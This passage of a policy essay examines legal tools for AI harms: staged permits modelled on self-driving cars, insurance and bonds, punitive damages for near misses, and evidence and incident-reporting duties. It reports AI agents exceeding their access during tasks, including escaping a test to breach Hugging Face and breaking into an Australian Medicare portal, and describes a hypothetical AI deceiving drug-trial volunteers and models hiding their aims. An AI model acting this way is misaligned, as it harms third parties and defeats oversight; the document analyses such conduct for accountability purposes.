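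Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the suspension returned it to the first stage. The DMV took 22 days to stop the driverless cars, far less than a lawsuit would have taken. Cruise also paid comparatively small financial penalties: $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

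The case also shows how much a permit system depends on what companies disclose. The DMV's current rules require cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the missing information in this case was about what happened afterward. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a log that ends when an alarm sounds. A better rule would require companies to keep logging until the agent has stopped and staff have contained the damage.

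### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

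McGee had to watch the road while using Autopilot, and Tesla argued that it should not have to pay for a distracted driver's mistake. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami nevertheless found Tesla 33% responsible for the fatal crash, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The jury decided that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

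The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability for negligence, so Tesla owes only its own share, about $42.6 million, with $19.5 million going to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, so it owes about $243 million in total. McGee had already settled with the victims. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

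The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was pending before the Eleventh Circuit that summer. In July, a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would impose a duty to adopt non-standard car features (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026)). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million.

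If the verdict stands, a company can't escape responsibility just by telling a customer to supervise. The accounting firm would be in a similar position if it told the furniture maker's bookkeeper to watch the agent but designed the service so that she soon stopped doing so.

The case also shows a gap in California's permits, which cover only cars that can drive without constant human monitoring. A system like Autopilot would not have needed one. Companies can therefore avoid the permit process by selling a system that performs most of the task and making the customer responsible for the rest. A permit for AI agents should cover supervised systems too, and require evidence that ordinary customers actually supervise them.

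### The UK's authorized company

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorize a car's self-driving feature before people can use it, and a company must be responsible for how the car drives itself. This company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", is usually the manufacturer or the software developer. It must have a good reputation, sound finances and the ability to keep the car safe. The Act also calls for safety principles under which authorized cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

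While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, but she remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance. If the car asks her to take over, she becomes responsible for the driving again after a set transition period. If nobody on board is in charge of the car, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

An earlier British law, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't need to find out whether the software or the driver was at fault.

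The 2024 Act also addresses the failures in the American cases. It makes it a crime for an authorized company to misstate or withhold safety information, and it restricts marketing that could make drivers think an assistance system can drive by itself. But the Act would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot required his constant attention and so would not have qualified as self-driving. Most of the Act is not yet in operation. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

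Responsibility could be divided the same way for agents. The accounting firm would answer for everything the invoice agent does on its own. The bookkeeper would be responsible only for decisions the agent clearly handed to her, with enough information and time to make them.

### Why general-purpose AI is harder to license

A self-driving car performs one task, driving on public roads under familiar traffic laws, and regulators can compare it with human drivers. A general-purpose model might write software, give medical advice and pay invoices. Passing a test in one of these tasks is little evidence of how the model will perform in the others, and customers will find uses that the developer never tested.

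Regulators could instead license particular uses of a model. California already does this in part for self-driving cars, as its permits cover only the conditions the company has declared. A business would need a permit for an agent that can move other people's money or change their records, but not for one that suggests recipes. This would keep the number of applications manageable.

Permits for uses would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. Developers of the most capable models would need a separate permit at an earlier stage. Aguirre wants them to guarantee safety and controllability before developing or deploying these systems. A more modest first stage would copy California's requirement for testing under controlled conditions. Before testing a model's ability to hack, a developer would have to show an inspector that the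 test computers can't reach the internet.

Software also changes faster than cars. California requires a new application, with 25,000 more test miles, for any of seven changes, including new areas, new road types and a top speed increase of more than 15 miles per hour. The list does not include new versions of the driving software. Replacing an AI agent's underlying model may be the most important change, so a permit should not automatically carry over to the new model.

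For open-weight models, suspension would have little effect because the developer can't recall the copies. The regulator could still suspend the permits of businesses that use the models.

### A staged permit for the invoice agent

The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the firm must show to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Prepare work for 5 clients, while employees carry out every action | The agent tries to use none of 300 planted passwords |
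| Limited service | Act for up to 20 clients, with human approval of risky actions | Software and reviewers together stop at least 84 of 100 planted errors, and six months of reports reveal no unresolved danger |
| General service | Act for any number of clients, with the same approvals | The firm repeats the tests every year |

The firm can't prove much by running the agent without incident. Suppose the regulator wanted to be 95% sure that an agent taking 20,000 actions a day would attempt fewer than one harmful action a month. It would need to see about 1.8 million actions without a harmful one. A trial with a tenth of the clients would take 900 days to reach that number.

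Planted tests provide evidence much sooner. If the agent ignores all 300 planted passwords, the regulator can be 95% confident that it would use fewer than about 1% of such passwords. This assumes that the planted passwords resemble real ones and that the agent doesn't behave better because it recognizes a test. If the firm stops 84 of 100 planted errors, the true share it stops is probably between 76% and 90%. The low end of that range is just above the 75% in the original example.

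The earlier combination of software and reviewers, which prevented 63% of harmful actions, would probably fail this test. The test could be too strict, because the supervision was still worth its cost. The regulator might let a firm using this combination expand to 40 clients while it improves, instead of keeping it at 20.

The permit would also require proof of funds. The $5 million that California requires for self-driving cars would cover only a tenth of the $50 million loss in the example, and less than 4% of the victims' losses in *Benavides*. If the firm switched to a new model, the firm would return to the trial stage until the agent passed the password test again. If reports revealed a new danger, the regulator could remove the agent's access to email or require approval of every action. The regulator could suspend the permit at once if the firm hid an incident.

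Legislators should say that a permit, like compliance with safety standards, does not protect its holder from lawsuits. In aviation, government approval has largely given manufacturers that protection. Guerra and colleagues explain that an autopilot that satisfies the federal regulator is unlikely to pose a danger that a court would consider reasonably foreseeable, so product liability claims against its maker usually fail.

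### The European Commission's powers

The European Union doesn't require developers to get permission before they release a general-purpose model. But since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

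These powers resemble the DMV's power to restrict or suspend a permit, but the Act has no equivalent of the DMV's earlier stages. The developer releases the model first, and the Commission then needs a reason to intervene. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission might be unable to stop an internal test like OpenAI's. The accounting firm could lose access to its model if the Commission ordered a withdrawal, but it would not need the Commission's approval to launch its agent.

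### Court orders

A court can order a company to stop a dangerous activity, usually when damages would not be an adequate remedy. If the invoice agent kept breaking into the timber supplier's system, for example, the supplier could ask for an injunction against the accounting firm. This would be easier than stopping an agent that had not yet harmed anyone, because the supplier could point to the earlier break-ins.

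Public Citizen and three other nonprofits ask for much more in a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about catastrophe, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and using AI systems to improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). A day after the filing, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

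The law fits this purpose in one respect, because it allows private plaintiffs to seek an injunction but not damages. But they must show that they lost money or property through the challenged practices, which is harder for an advocacy group than for a company whose records an AI agent deleted. The developers can also argue that California chose in SB 53 to require safety frameworks and reports, and that a judge should not add a ban.

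A permit system would require the companies to show that their models were safe enough to release, whereas in this lawsuit the nonprofits have to persuade a judge that the companies are breaking the law. If they succeed, the judge will also have to decide what evidence would allow development to resume, and will lack the engineers and incident reports that a specialized regulator could use.

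## Making sure companies can pay

Permits often require proof that a company has the funds to pay damages. A company that could owe more than it owns is called judgment-proof, and Shavell showed in 1986 that such a company takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity.

### A loss larger than the company

The problem is worst for rare disasters. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a developer's agents have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, for instance by stopping payments at several large banks. Supervision would cost $1 million a year and cut the chance to 0.02%. That would prevent $8 million of expected harm a year (0.08% × $10 billion), a net gain to society of $7 million.

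But if the developer has only $500 million in assets, supervision saves it $0.4 million a year in expected damages (0.08% × $500 million), so it doesn't supervise. Neither strict liability nor higher damages would change its decision.

Suppose the law requires the developer to carry $2 billion of insurance. An insurer that sets premiums at the expected cost of claims would charge $2 million a year without supervision and $0.4 million with it. Supervision costs the developer $1 million but saves it $1.6 million in premiums, so the developer supervises, even though the policy covers only a fifth of the loss. Any policy above $1.25 billion would have this effect.

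The insurer has to know whether the developer supervises. If the insurer charged $2 million either way, supervision would not lower the premium. The economist Judson Boomhower explains in his dissertation, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), that such a premium works like a tax. It drives out some companies that do more harm than good, but it doesn't make the rest more careful. They may even take less care, because paying the premium leaves them with less to lose.

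Large developers can pay much more than $500 million. In its securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported $17 billion of third-quarter revenue, an operating loss of $567 million, and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, according to Fortune. A $10 billion judgment would equal almost eight weeks of that revenue, and the company could probably borrow or sell shares to pay it. After a judgment of several hundred billion dollars, however, victims might have to compete with the company's suppliers for whatever money was left. Even the largest developers may therefore be judgment-proof in the worst disasters, and a startup or an accounting firm may be so in fairly ordinary ones.

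### Bonds and the Texas oil wells

A bond is money, or a guarantee of money, that a company provides before it starts a risky activity. The company can deposit its own funds with the state or buy a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay up to a fixed sum. If the insurer has to pay, it tries to recover the money from the company, unlike an ordinary liability insurer, so the company still has a reason to be careful.

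Many small oil and gas producers in Texas went out of business without plugging their wells, which left the state to do it. Unplugged wells can pollute groundwater. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a 2001 Texas law that made all producers post bonds. Producers with good records could previously pay $100 a year instead.

Each firm became subject to the rule when it next renewed its yearly operating license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first registered, so firms couldn't choose it. This let Boomhower compare similar firms that came under the rule at different times.

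A firm with up to ten wells could post a $25,000 bond. Insurers typically charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value a year, but could charge more than 10% to 15% if a firm had little money or a poor safety record. The bond would cost $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%.

About one firm in ten would normally have left the industry at renewal. The requirement raised this by five to seven percentage points, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, and most of the firms it drove out were small. Environmental results improved as well:

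- Firms that closed left 65% fewer abandoned wells per lease.
- Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%.
- Well blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69%.

Blowouts might have become rarer for other reasons, such as better equipment. Using Louisiana as a comparison, Boomhower estimated a fall of 51%, though less precisely. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) points out that violations fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones, as one would expect if small firms had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid paying.

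The bonds were tiny compared with the cost of a serious blowout, which can reach tens of millions of dollars. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from risky firms leaving the industry, with most of their production moving to larger firms with better records. Requiring a bond for AI agents might similarly drive out the businesses least able to pay for harm, but it could also drive out a careful startup that can't provide the collateral an insurer wants.

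Lawmakers often set bonds too low. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds did not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well in 11 of 13 American states. Companies can also pass a risk on to a firm with less to lose. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) examined hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023 and found that low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms, and that transferred wells were less likely to be plugged later. An AI company could similarly sell its riskiest agent business to a company with few assets. A law could prevent this by requiring the buyer to post a bond before the sale, or by keeping the seller liable if the buyer can't pay.

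Bonds work best for costs that are likely and easy to estimate, such as plugging a well. They are poorly suited to the $10 billion loss. Even a developer that could deposit $2 billion in cash might earn three percentage points less on the deposit than by investing the money in its business. The deposit would then cost $60 million a year, although the expected harm without supervision is only $10 million a year.

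### Insurance and leaking fuel tanks

Insurance is cheaper for rare losses because one fund can cover many companies that are unlikely to need it at the same time. American gas stations provide evidence on whether insurance also makes companies more careful. Under federal rules issued in 1988, owners of underground fuel tanks must show that they could pay at least $1 million for each leak. Many stations are small businesses, and a serious leak can cost more than the station will ever earn.

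In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011), Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther found that insurance reduced toxic releases from these tanks. They argue that fines fail when small firms can escape them through bankruptcy, and that safety rules fail when the government has too few inspectors. An official can check an insurance certificate much more easily than the condition of a tank. Boomhower reports in a dissertation that leaks fell in seven states after owners had to buy private insurance, but cautions that the study used statewide totals, which reveal little about how individual firms responded.

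*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) used data on individual gas stations to compare Michigan with its neighbors Illinois and Indiana. All three states had created public funds to pay for tank leaks. Owners typically paid the fund $100 per tank each year, whether the tank was new or badly corroded. By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois rescued its fund with a higher gasoline tax, while Michigan closed its fund. Michigan owners then turned to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks.

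After that, the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the neighboring states. Over eight years, this meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks and saved about $400 million. Owners had closed or replaced old tanks before they leaked, because doing so lowered their premiums.

Michigan's owners were insured both before and after the change, so the improvement came from linking the price to the risk. Compulsory insurance for AI agents would likewise do little for safety if every firm paid the same premium. Suppose the accounting firm had to insure the full $50 million loss. A premium based on risk would fall from $2 million to $0.5 million a year if risky payments required human approval, saving more than the $1 million that approval would cost. The insurer could set the premium by planting forged invoices and counting how many the reviewers stopped.

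Insurers know a lot about fuel tanks because thousands of leaks happen each year across the United States. They have much less evidence for pricing a loss that an AI model might cause once in a thousand years, especially when its developer will replace the model within months. A safe company may have to close if insurers overestimate its risk, while underestimating the risk lets a dangerous company operate cheaply. Where insurance is compulsory, insurers can also effectively ban a company from operating by refusing to sell it a policy, even though no regulator has decided on a ban and the company may have no way to appeal.

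### The American nuclear scheme

Nuclear power has the same combination of rare accidents and enormous losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes reactor operators share the cost of an accident at any of their reactors. The table shows the amounts for large reactors, using figures from the Congressional Research Service (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
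|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | $500 million | The insurer of the site where the accident happened |
| Deferred premiums | Up to $158 million per reactor, $15 billion in all | The operators of all 95 reactors in the pool |
| Surcharge | Up to 5% more, about $7.9 million per reactor | The same operators |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | No fixed amount | Congress decides whether to provide more relief |

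A group of private insurers provides the first layer. In 2025 the group charged an average of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. Operators pay the deferred premiums only after an accident whose cost exceeds that layer, and can pay in yearly installments, as the American Nuclear Society explains. If claims seem likely to use up much of the money, a federal court must approve a plan for who gets paid first.

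In many other countries, only the operator of a nuclear reactor is liable for an accident. Under American law, the reactor's designer or a parts supplier can also be liable, but the operator's cover pays on its behalf. Either way, victims have one source of money and don't need to find out which company in the supply chain could afford to pay them. A similar rule for AI could let the timber supplier claim from the developer's cover even if the accounting firm had caused the loss and gone bankrupt.

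The pool raises a large sum without making anyone set it aside in advance. It also gives operators a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. But it spreads the cost so widely that the operator responsible for an accident pays little of it. After a $10 billion accident, insurance would cover $500 million and the remaining $9.5 billion would come to $100 million per reactor. A company that owned only the reactor that failed would pay 1% of the harm through the pool, the same as a company with one safe reactor. The company whose reactor failed would also lose its plant, whereas an AI company might be able to correct its model and keep operating. An AI pool would therefore need to charge members according to their risk, or make the member that caused the harm pay more.

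The pool would also have far fewer members. If it had five frontier developers instead of 95 reactors, each would have to promise $3 billion to match the reactors' $15 billion in deferred premiums. An AI disaster could scare investors away from the whole industry just as the other four developers needed to raise the money.

### Caps and government backstops

The Price-Anderson Act also caps the nuclear industry's liability at the total of these layers. A cap makes an industry easier to finance, because investors and insurers know the most they could lose. Legislators can offer a cap in exchange for guaranteed cover, which makes victims of moderately large accidents more likely to be compensated.

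Weil opposes a liability cap for frontier AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that the nuclear model makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. If it is meant to prevent disasters, developers should have to worry about losses above the cap too. He adds that regulators can rely on detailed rules instead of unlimited liability for nuclear plants because they know how to make the plants safe, but nobody yet knows how to write such rules for the most advanced AI.

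How much a cap weakens deterrence depends on how much the company could otherwise pay. A $16.3 billion cap would make no difference to a developer with $500 million in assets and $2 billion of insurance. For a developer that could raise $100 billion, it would reduce the company's maximum loss by about five sixths.

A government backstop pays victims when the companies' money runs out, but it can make companies and their investors less careful if they expect taxpayers to bear the worst losses. The government could charge companies for this protection, and the Michigan fund shows why it should not charge them all the same fee. However, a public agency may find it politically difficult to rate one developer as five times as dangerous as another.

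### When insurers act as regulators

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect a company, require it to follow a safety code, make it pay the first part of any loss, and refuse to renew its policy. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings. But insurance also protects a company from the consequences of carelessness, which gives it less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts outweigh it.

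Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out when insurance is likely to reduce risk. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the article. The first condition is that companies take too little care without insurance, for instance because they lack the assets to pay damages, are racing their competitors, or have overconfident founders. The second is that the insurer can observe the risk and has an incentive to reduce it. Some insurers have instead underpriced policies to win customers, accepted superficial compliance in place of real precautions, or encouraged companies to hide information that victims could use in court.

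Trout expects insurers to help more when a rare disaster harms outsiders than when a product harms the customer who bought it, since customers can already punish the maker by buying elsewhere. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes, which is similar to what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face seven months later.

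Trout therefore argues for requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, rather than making every AI company buy a small policy. Ideally, the developers would jointly own a single specialized insurer. Without competitors, this insurer would not have to underprice risk to win business, and it could pay for safety research that benefits all its members. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because the developer would still be relying on its own money.

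An insurer owned by the largest developers could set terms that suit them and that a new competitor can't meet. Its members might also prefer low premiums to strict inspections, particularly if years pass without a disaster. A government that required such insurance would need to supervise the insurer's prices and let newcomers appeal. The plan also doesn't cover the accounting firm, which would need a smaller policy from an ordinary insurer.

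Insurers have no particular reason to prefer human supervision to other safeguards. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* proposes insurance as an alternative to mandatory human oversight of AI legal advice because it considers such oversight too expensive for people who can't afford a lawyer. Insurers would track each service's errors and charge less accurate services higher premiums. Similarly, an insurer for the invoice agent might give a bigger discount for removing the agent's access to old emails than for hiring reviewers.

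### What insurers cover now

Businesses' existing policies may not cover harm from AI. Since January 2026, the standard wording that many American insurers use for general liability policies has included optional exclusions for generative AI. If the accounting firm's insurer adopted the broadest of them, the firm might have no cover for the timber supplier's claim. Even without an exclusion, a general liability policy may not pay for lost business when nobody was hurt and no physical property was damaged.

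In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London also began covering businesses for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy might pay if the invoice agent's error rate rose after an update, but not if the agent had always made that many mistakes. Catastrophes are harder to insure. Trout notes that policies typically exclude them and expects a market for insuring AI developers against catastrophic risks to emerge only if governments intervene. If a law simply ordered developers to buy $2 billion of cover, they might find nobody willing to sell it. Legislators could start with a smaller amount and raise it as insurers gain experience, or have the government insure the part that private companies refuse.

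### Punitive damages for near misses

No insurance policy is large enough to cover the worst disasters, and some of them might leave no working courts. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to address these cases. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and has trouble finding volunteers. Instead of telling the company, it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The court would award the volunteers ordinary compensation and add punitive damages, because the system deceived people in ways nobody intended and a more capable system with the same tendency might have waited for a chance to do far more harm.

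For the developer with $500 million in assets, a $10 billion catastrophe would leave $9.5 billion unpaid. If there are 20 near misses for every catastrophe, the chance of a near miss is 2% a year. Under the proposal, a court could then charge $475 million for each near miss ($9.5 billion ÷ 20), which the developer can just afford. If supervision also cut the chance of a near miss by 80%, to 0.4%, it would save the developer an expected $7.6 million a year in punitive damages. Together with the $0.4 million it already saved, this makes $8 million, which equals the expected harm that supervision prevents.

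With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the award would have to be $950 million, which the developer could not pay. Weil similarly points out that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten.

The most dangerous systems might give the fewest warnings, because a model that hides its aims until it can achieve them causes no small accidents for a court to punish. A developer could also train away the behavior that leads to lawsuits without removing the underlying tendency, which would lower the developer's expected damages but not the chance of a catastrophe.

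Courts would also have to estimate how large the catastrophe might have been and how likely it was. Weil acknowledges that nobody has a reliable method for this and wants safety researchers to develop one. In the example, a court that believed there were 40 near misses per catastrophe when there were really 20 would set the award at half the right amount. Experts for the two sides could easily disagree by a factor of 100.

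American law creates further obstacles. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If a near miss caused $5 million of harm, a punitive award of $475 million would be 95 times the compensation. Some states also prohibit insurance against punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay them from its own assets, even if insurance were compulsory.

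Developers could conceal near misses, settle with the victims before a court examined the wider danger, or move to countries with weaker rules. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider having a government agency approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

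## Getting the evidence of harm

Insurance and assets matter only if victims can prove their case. A victim has to show which system acted, what it did and how that caused the loss, but the company that ran the system usually holds the records. If the victim can't get them, the company pays nothing, so missing evidence reduces the share of losses that companies pay for, just as a lack of assets does.

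### The timber supplier's claim, step by step

The timber supplier finds that its billing records are gone. It might blame a software fault or an employee, because whoever logged in had a valid password.

If the supplier suspects an outsider, it has to find out who that was. The login came from a computer at a cloud host, which won't name its customer without a court order. An American court can let the supplier sue an unnamed defendant and demand the name from the host, but by then the host may no longer know who was using that computer.

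The supplier next needs the agent's logs. If the accounting firm deletes logs after 30 days, they may be gone before the supplier's lawyer contacts the firm. American courts can penalize a company for losing evidence, but generally only if it should have expected a lawsuit when the evidence was lost.

Finally, the supplier must convince the court that the agent caused the loss, while the firm blames a faulty update to the billing software. The table gives illustrative chances of success at each step, assuming the supplier completed the earlier steps and can afford to sue.

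| Step | Under present rules | With duties to keep and disclose logs | With a presumption of causation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realize that an outsider deleted the records | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Trace the login to the accounting firm | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Obtain the agent's logs | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| Prove that the agent caused the loss | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| All four | 30% | 62% | 69% |

If the firm could pay any judgment in full, these totals would be its payment share. Under strict liability, human approval saves the firm money only if the share is above two thirds, so the firm would supervise its agent only in the last column. Making causation certain would alone raise the share to just 38%, because many victims would still not know whom to sue.

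A negligence claim is harder, because the supplier must also connect its loss to the firm's carelessness. If the firm skipped a safety test, the supplier has to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the firm would then have fixed it. Weil thinks this may be difficult because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the requirement in similar cases. For example, when a manufacturer fails to warn customers of a danger, some courts presume that they would have heeded a warning.

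The cost of suing can also stop the claim. Once the supplier has identified the firm, it has a 56% chance of winning under present rules (0.7 × 0.8), so a $200,000 claim is worth $112,000. American litigants usually pay their own costs, so the supplier won't sue if lawyers and an expert would cost $120,000. Under the rules in the last column, the claim would be worth $171,000, and the supplier would sue.

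### The Medicare breach

Even a government can depend on a developer to tell it what an AI agent did. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The agent couldn't find the figures, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*.

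Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It did so by emailing an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

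OpenAI's models had also accessed the websites of three other Australian agencies. OpenAI contacted the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare last, on 24 September, a day after the nonprofit research lab Transluce published evidence from public web records that agents were probing the institute's site in May and June.

The accounts of the Medicare breach conflict. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but Stanciuc reports that the agent took login credentials along with internal files. Security researchers doubted that the agent had needed to hack anything. Martin (2026) found in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the portal's own code sent visitors to an entrance that required no password. OpenAI's email suggests that the agent did more than use this entrance, since it describes the model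 making the server carry out instructions. But as of late September, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, so outsiders could not check these accounts.

Services Australia might have little to claim even with the logs. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to be involved, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Ramakrishnan discusses a similar case under American law, where an agent repeatedly enters a database without damaging it and the owner spends heavily investigating. Tort law currently gives the owner no remedy, so Ramakrishnan suggests that courts base a new duty on the hacking statute.

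### Five remedies

Lawmakers can make proof easier in five ways, listed here from the weakest to the strongest.

| Remedy | What it gives the victim | Why the victim may still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep logs | The evidence exists | The company keeps it private |
| Duty to report incidents | The victim learns who caused the harm | The report leaves out what matters |
| Court-ordered disclosure | The victim can read the company's records | Nobody can explain them to the court |
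| Presumption of defect or causation | The court accepts one point unless the company disproves it | The victim can't establish the facts that trigger the presumption |
| Reversed burden of proof | The company must disprove the point from the start | The company disproves it, or the victim has sued the wrong company |

A duty to keep logs should cover the agent's actions, the version of the model, and the instructions it received. Logs that the company deletes after 30 days would have been useless to Services Australia, which heard about the breach after 83 days. The six months that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems would have been enough. Cloud hosts would also have to record which customer used which computer. Keeping logs for a long time gives thieves more opportunity to steal what they contain, which may include clients' bank details.

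### The duty to report incidents

The White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure of AI incidents on 9 October 2026. Anthropic had just reported that one of its models, during testing, had submitted visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The task force called disclosure a national security obligation and not a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

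A statute would need to be more precise, because "immediately" could mean immediately after the incident or immediately after the company discovers it. If the reporting period begins only at discovery, a company can avoid reporting by never reviewing its logs. A better rule would start the reporting period when the company discovered the incident or would have discovered it through a reasonable review. The task force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so it may still settle such details.

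The report must also reach the victim. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so a victim can't use that law to get a copy. The law could require the company to contact each affected organization directly and get confirmation, which would have prevented the delay while the message sat in Services Australia's inbox.

Early reports can also help prevent further accidents. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer that has caused more harm than it can pay for may take greater risks, hoping to earn enough to survive the lawsuits. If a regulator learns of the first harm quickly, it can restrict the developer before a court decides the case.

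### Disclosure, presumptions and the burden of proof

American courts already order companies to hand over a great deal of evidence. But the supplier might receive millions of lines of logs and find nobody independent to interpret them. Ramakrishnan points out that many experts outside the frontier companies used to work for them, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models. His malfunction doctrine would let the supplier reach a jury without expert evidence.

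Legislators could go further and reverse the burden of proof, so that the accounting firm would have to prove that its agent did not delete the records. A complete log showing that the agent never logged in to the supplier's system would prove this, so every firm would have a reason to keep such logs. But a firm whose logs were incomplete for an innocent reason might have to pay for damage that a competitor's agent had caused. Legislators could limit this risk by requiring the victim to show first that the firm's agent was active on the system at the time.

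Making proof easier can also reduce what the public learns. A victim who has to prove fault searches the company's emails and questions its engineers. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, accuses OpenAI of compressing months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Some scholars prefer negligence because it brings such evidence to light. Ramakrishnan agrees that this is a benefit, but thinks it unfair to make a victim with a good claim bear extra costs to inform the public. He also expects lawyers to keep looking for evidence of serious wrongdoing, because it leads to larger awards.

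### The evidence rules in the European directive

Courts in many European countries order much less disclosure than American ones. The EU's new Product Liability Directive narrows the gap for people who sue over defective products. Under Article 9, once a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. The company can obtain evidence from the claimant under similar conditions.

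Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but requires courts to presume certain points, which the company can then try to disprove:

- The product was defective, if the company failed to disclose relevant evidence, the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such damage, or an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.
- The defect caused the damage, if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it.
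- Either point or both, if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them despite disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely.

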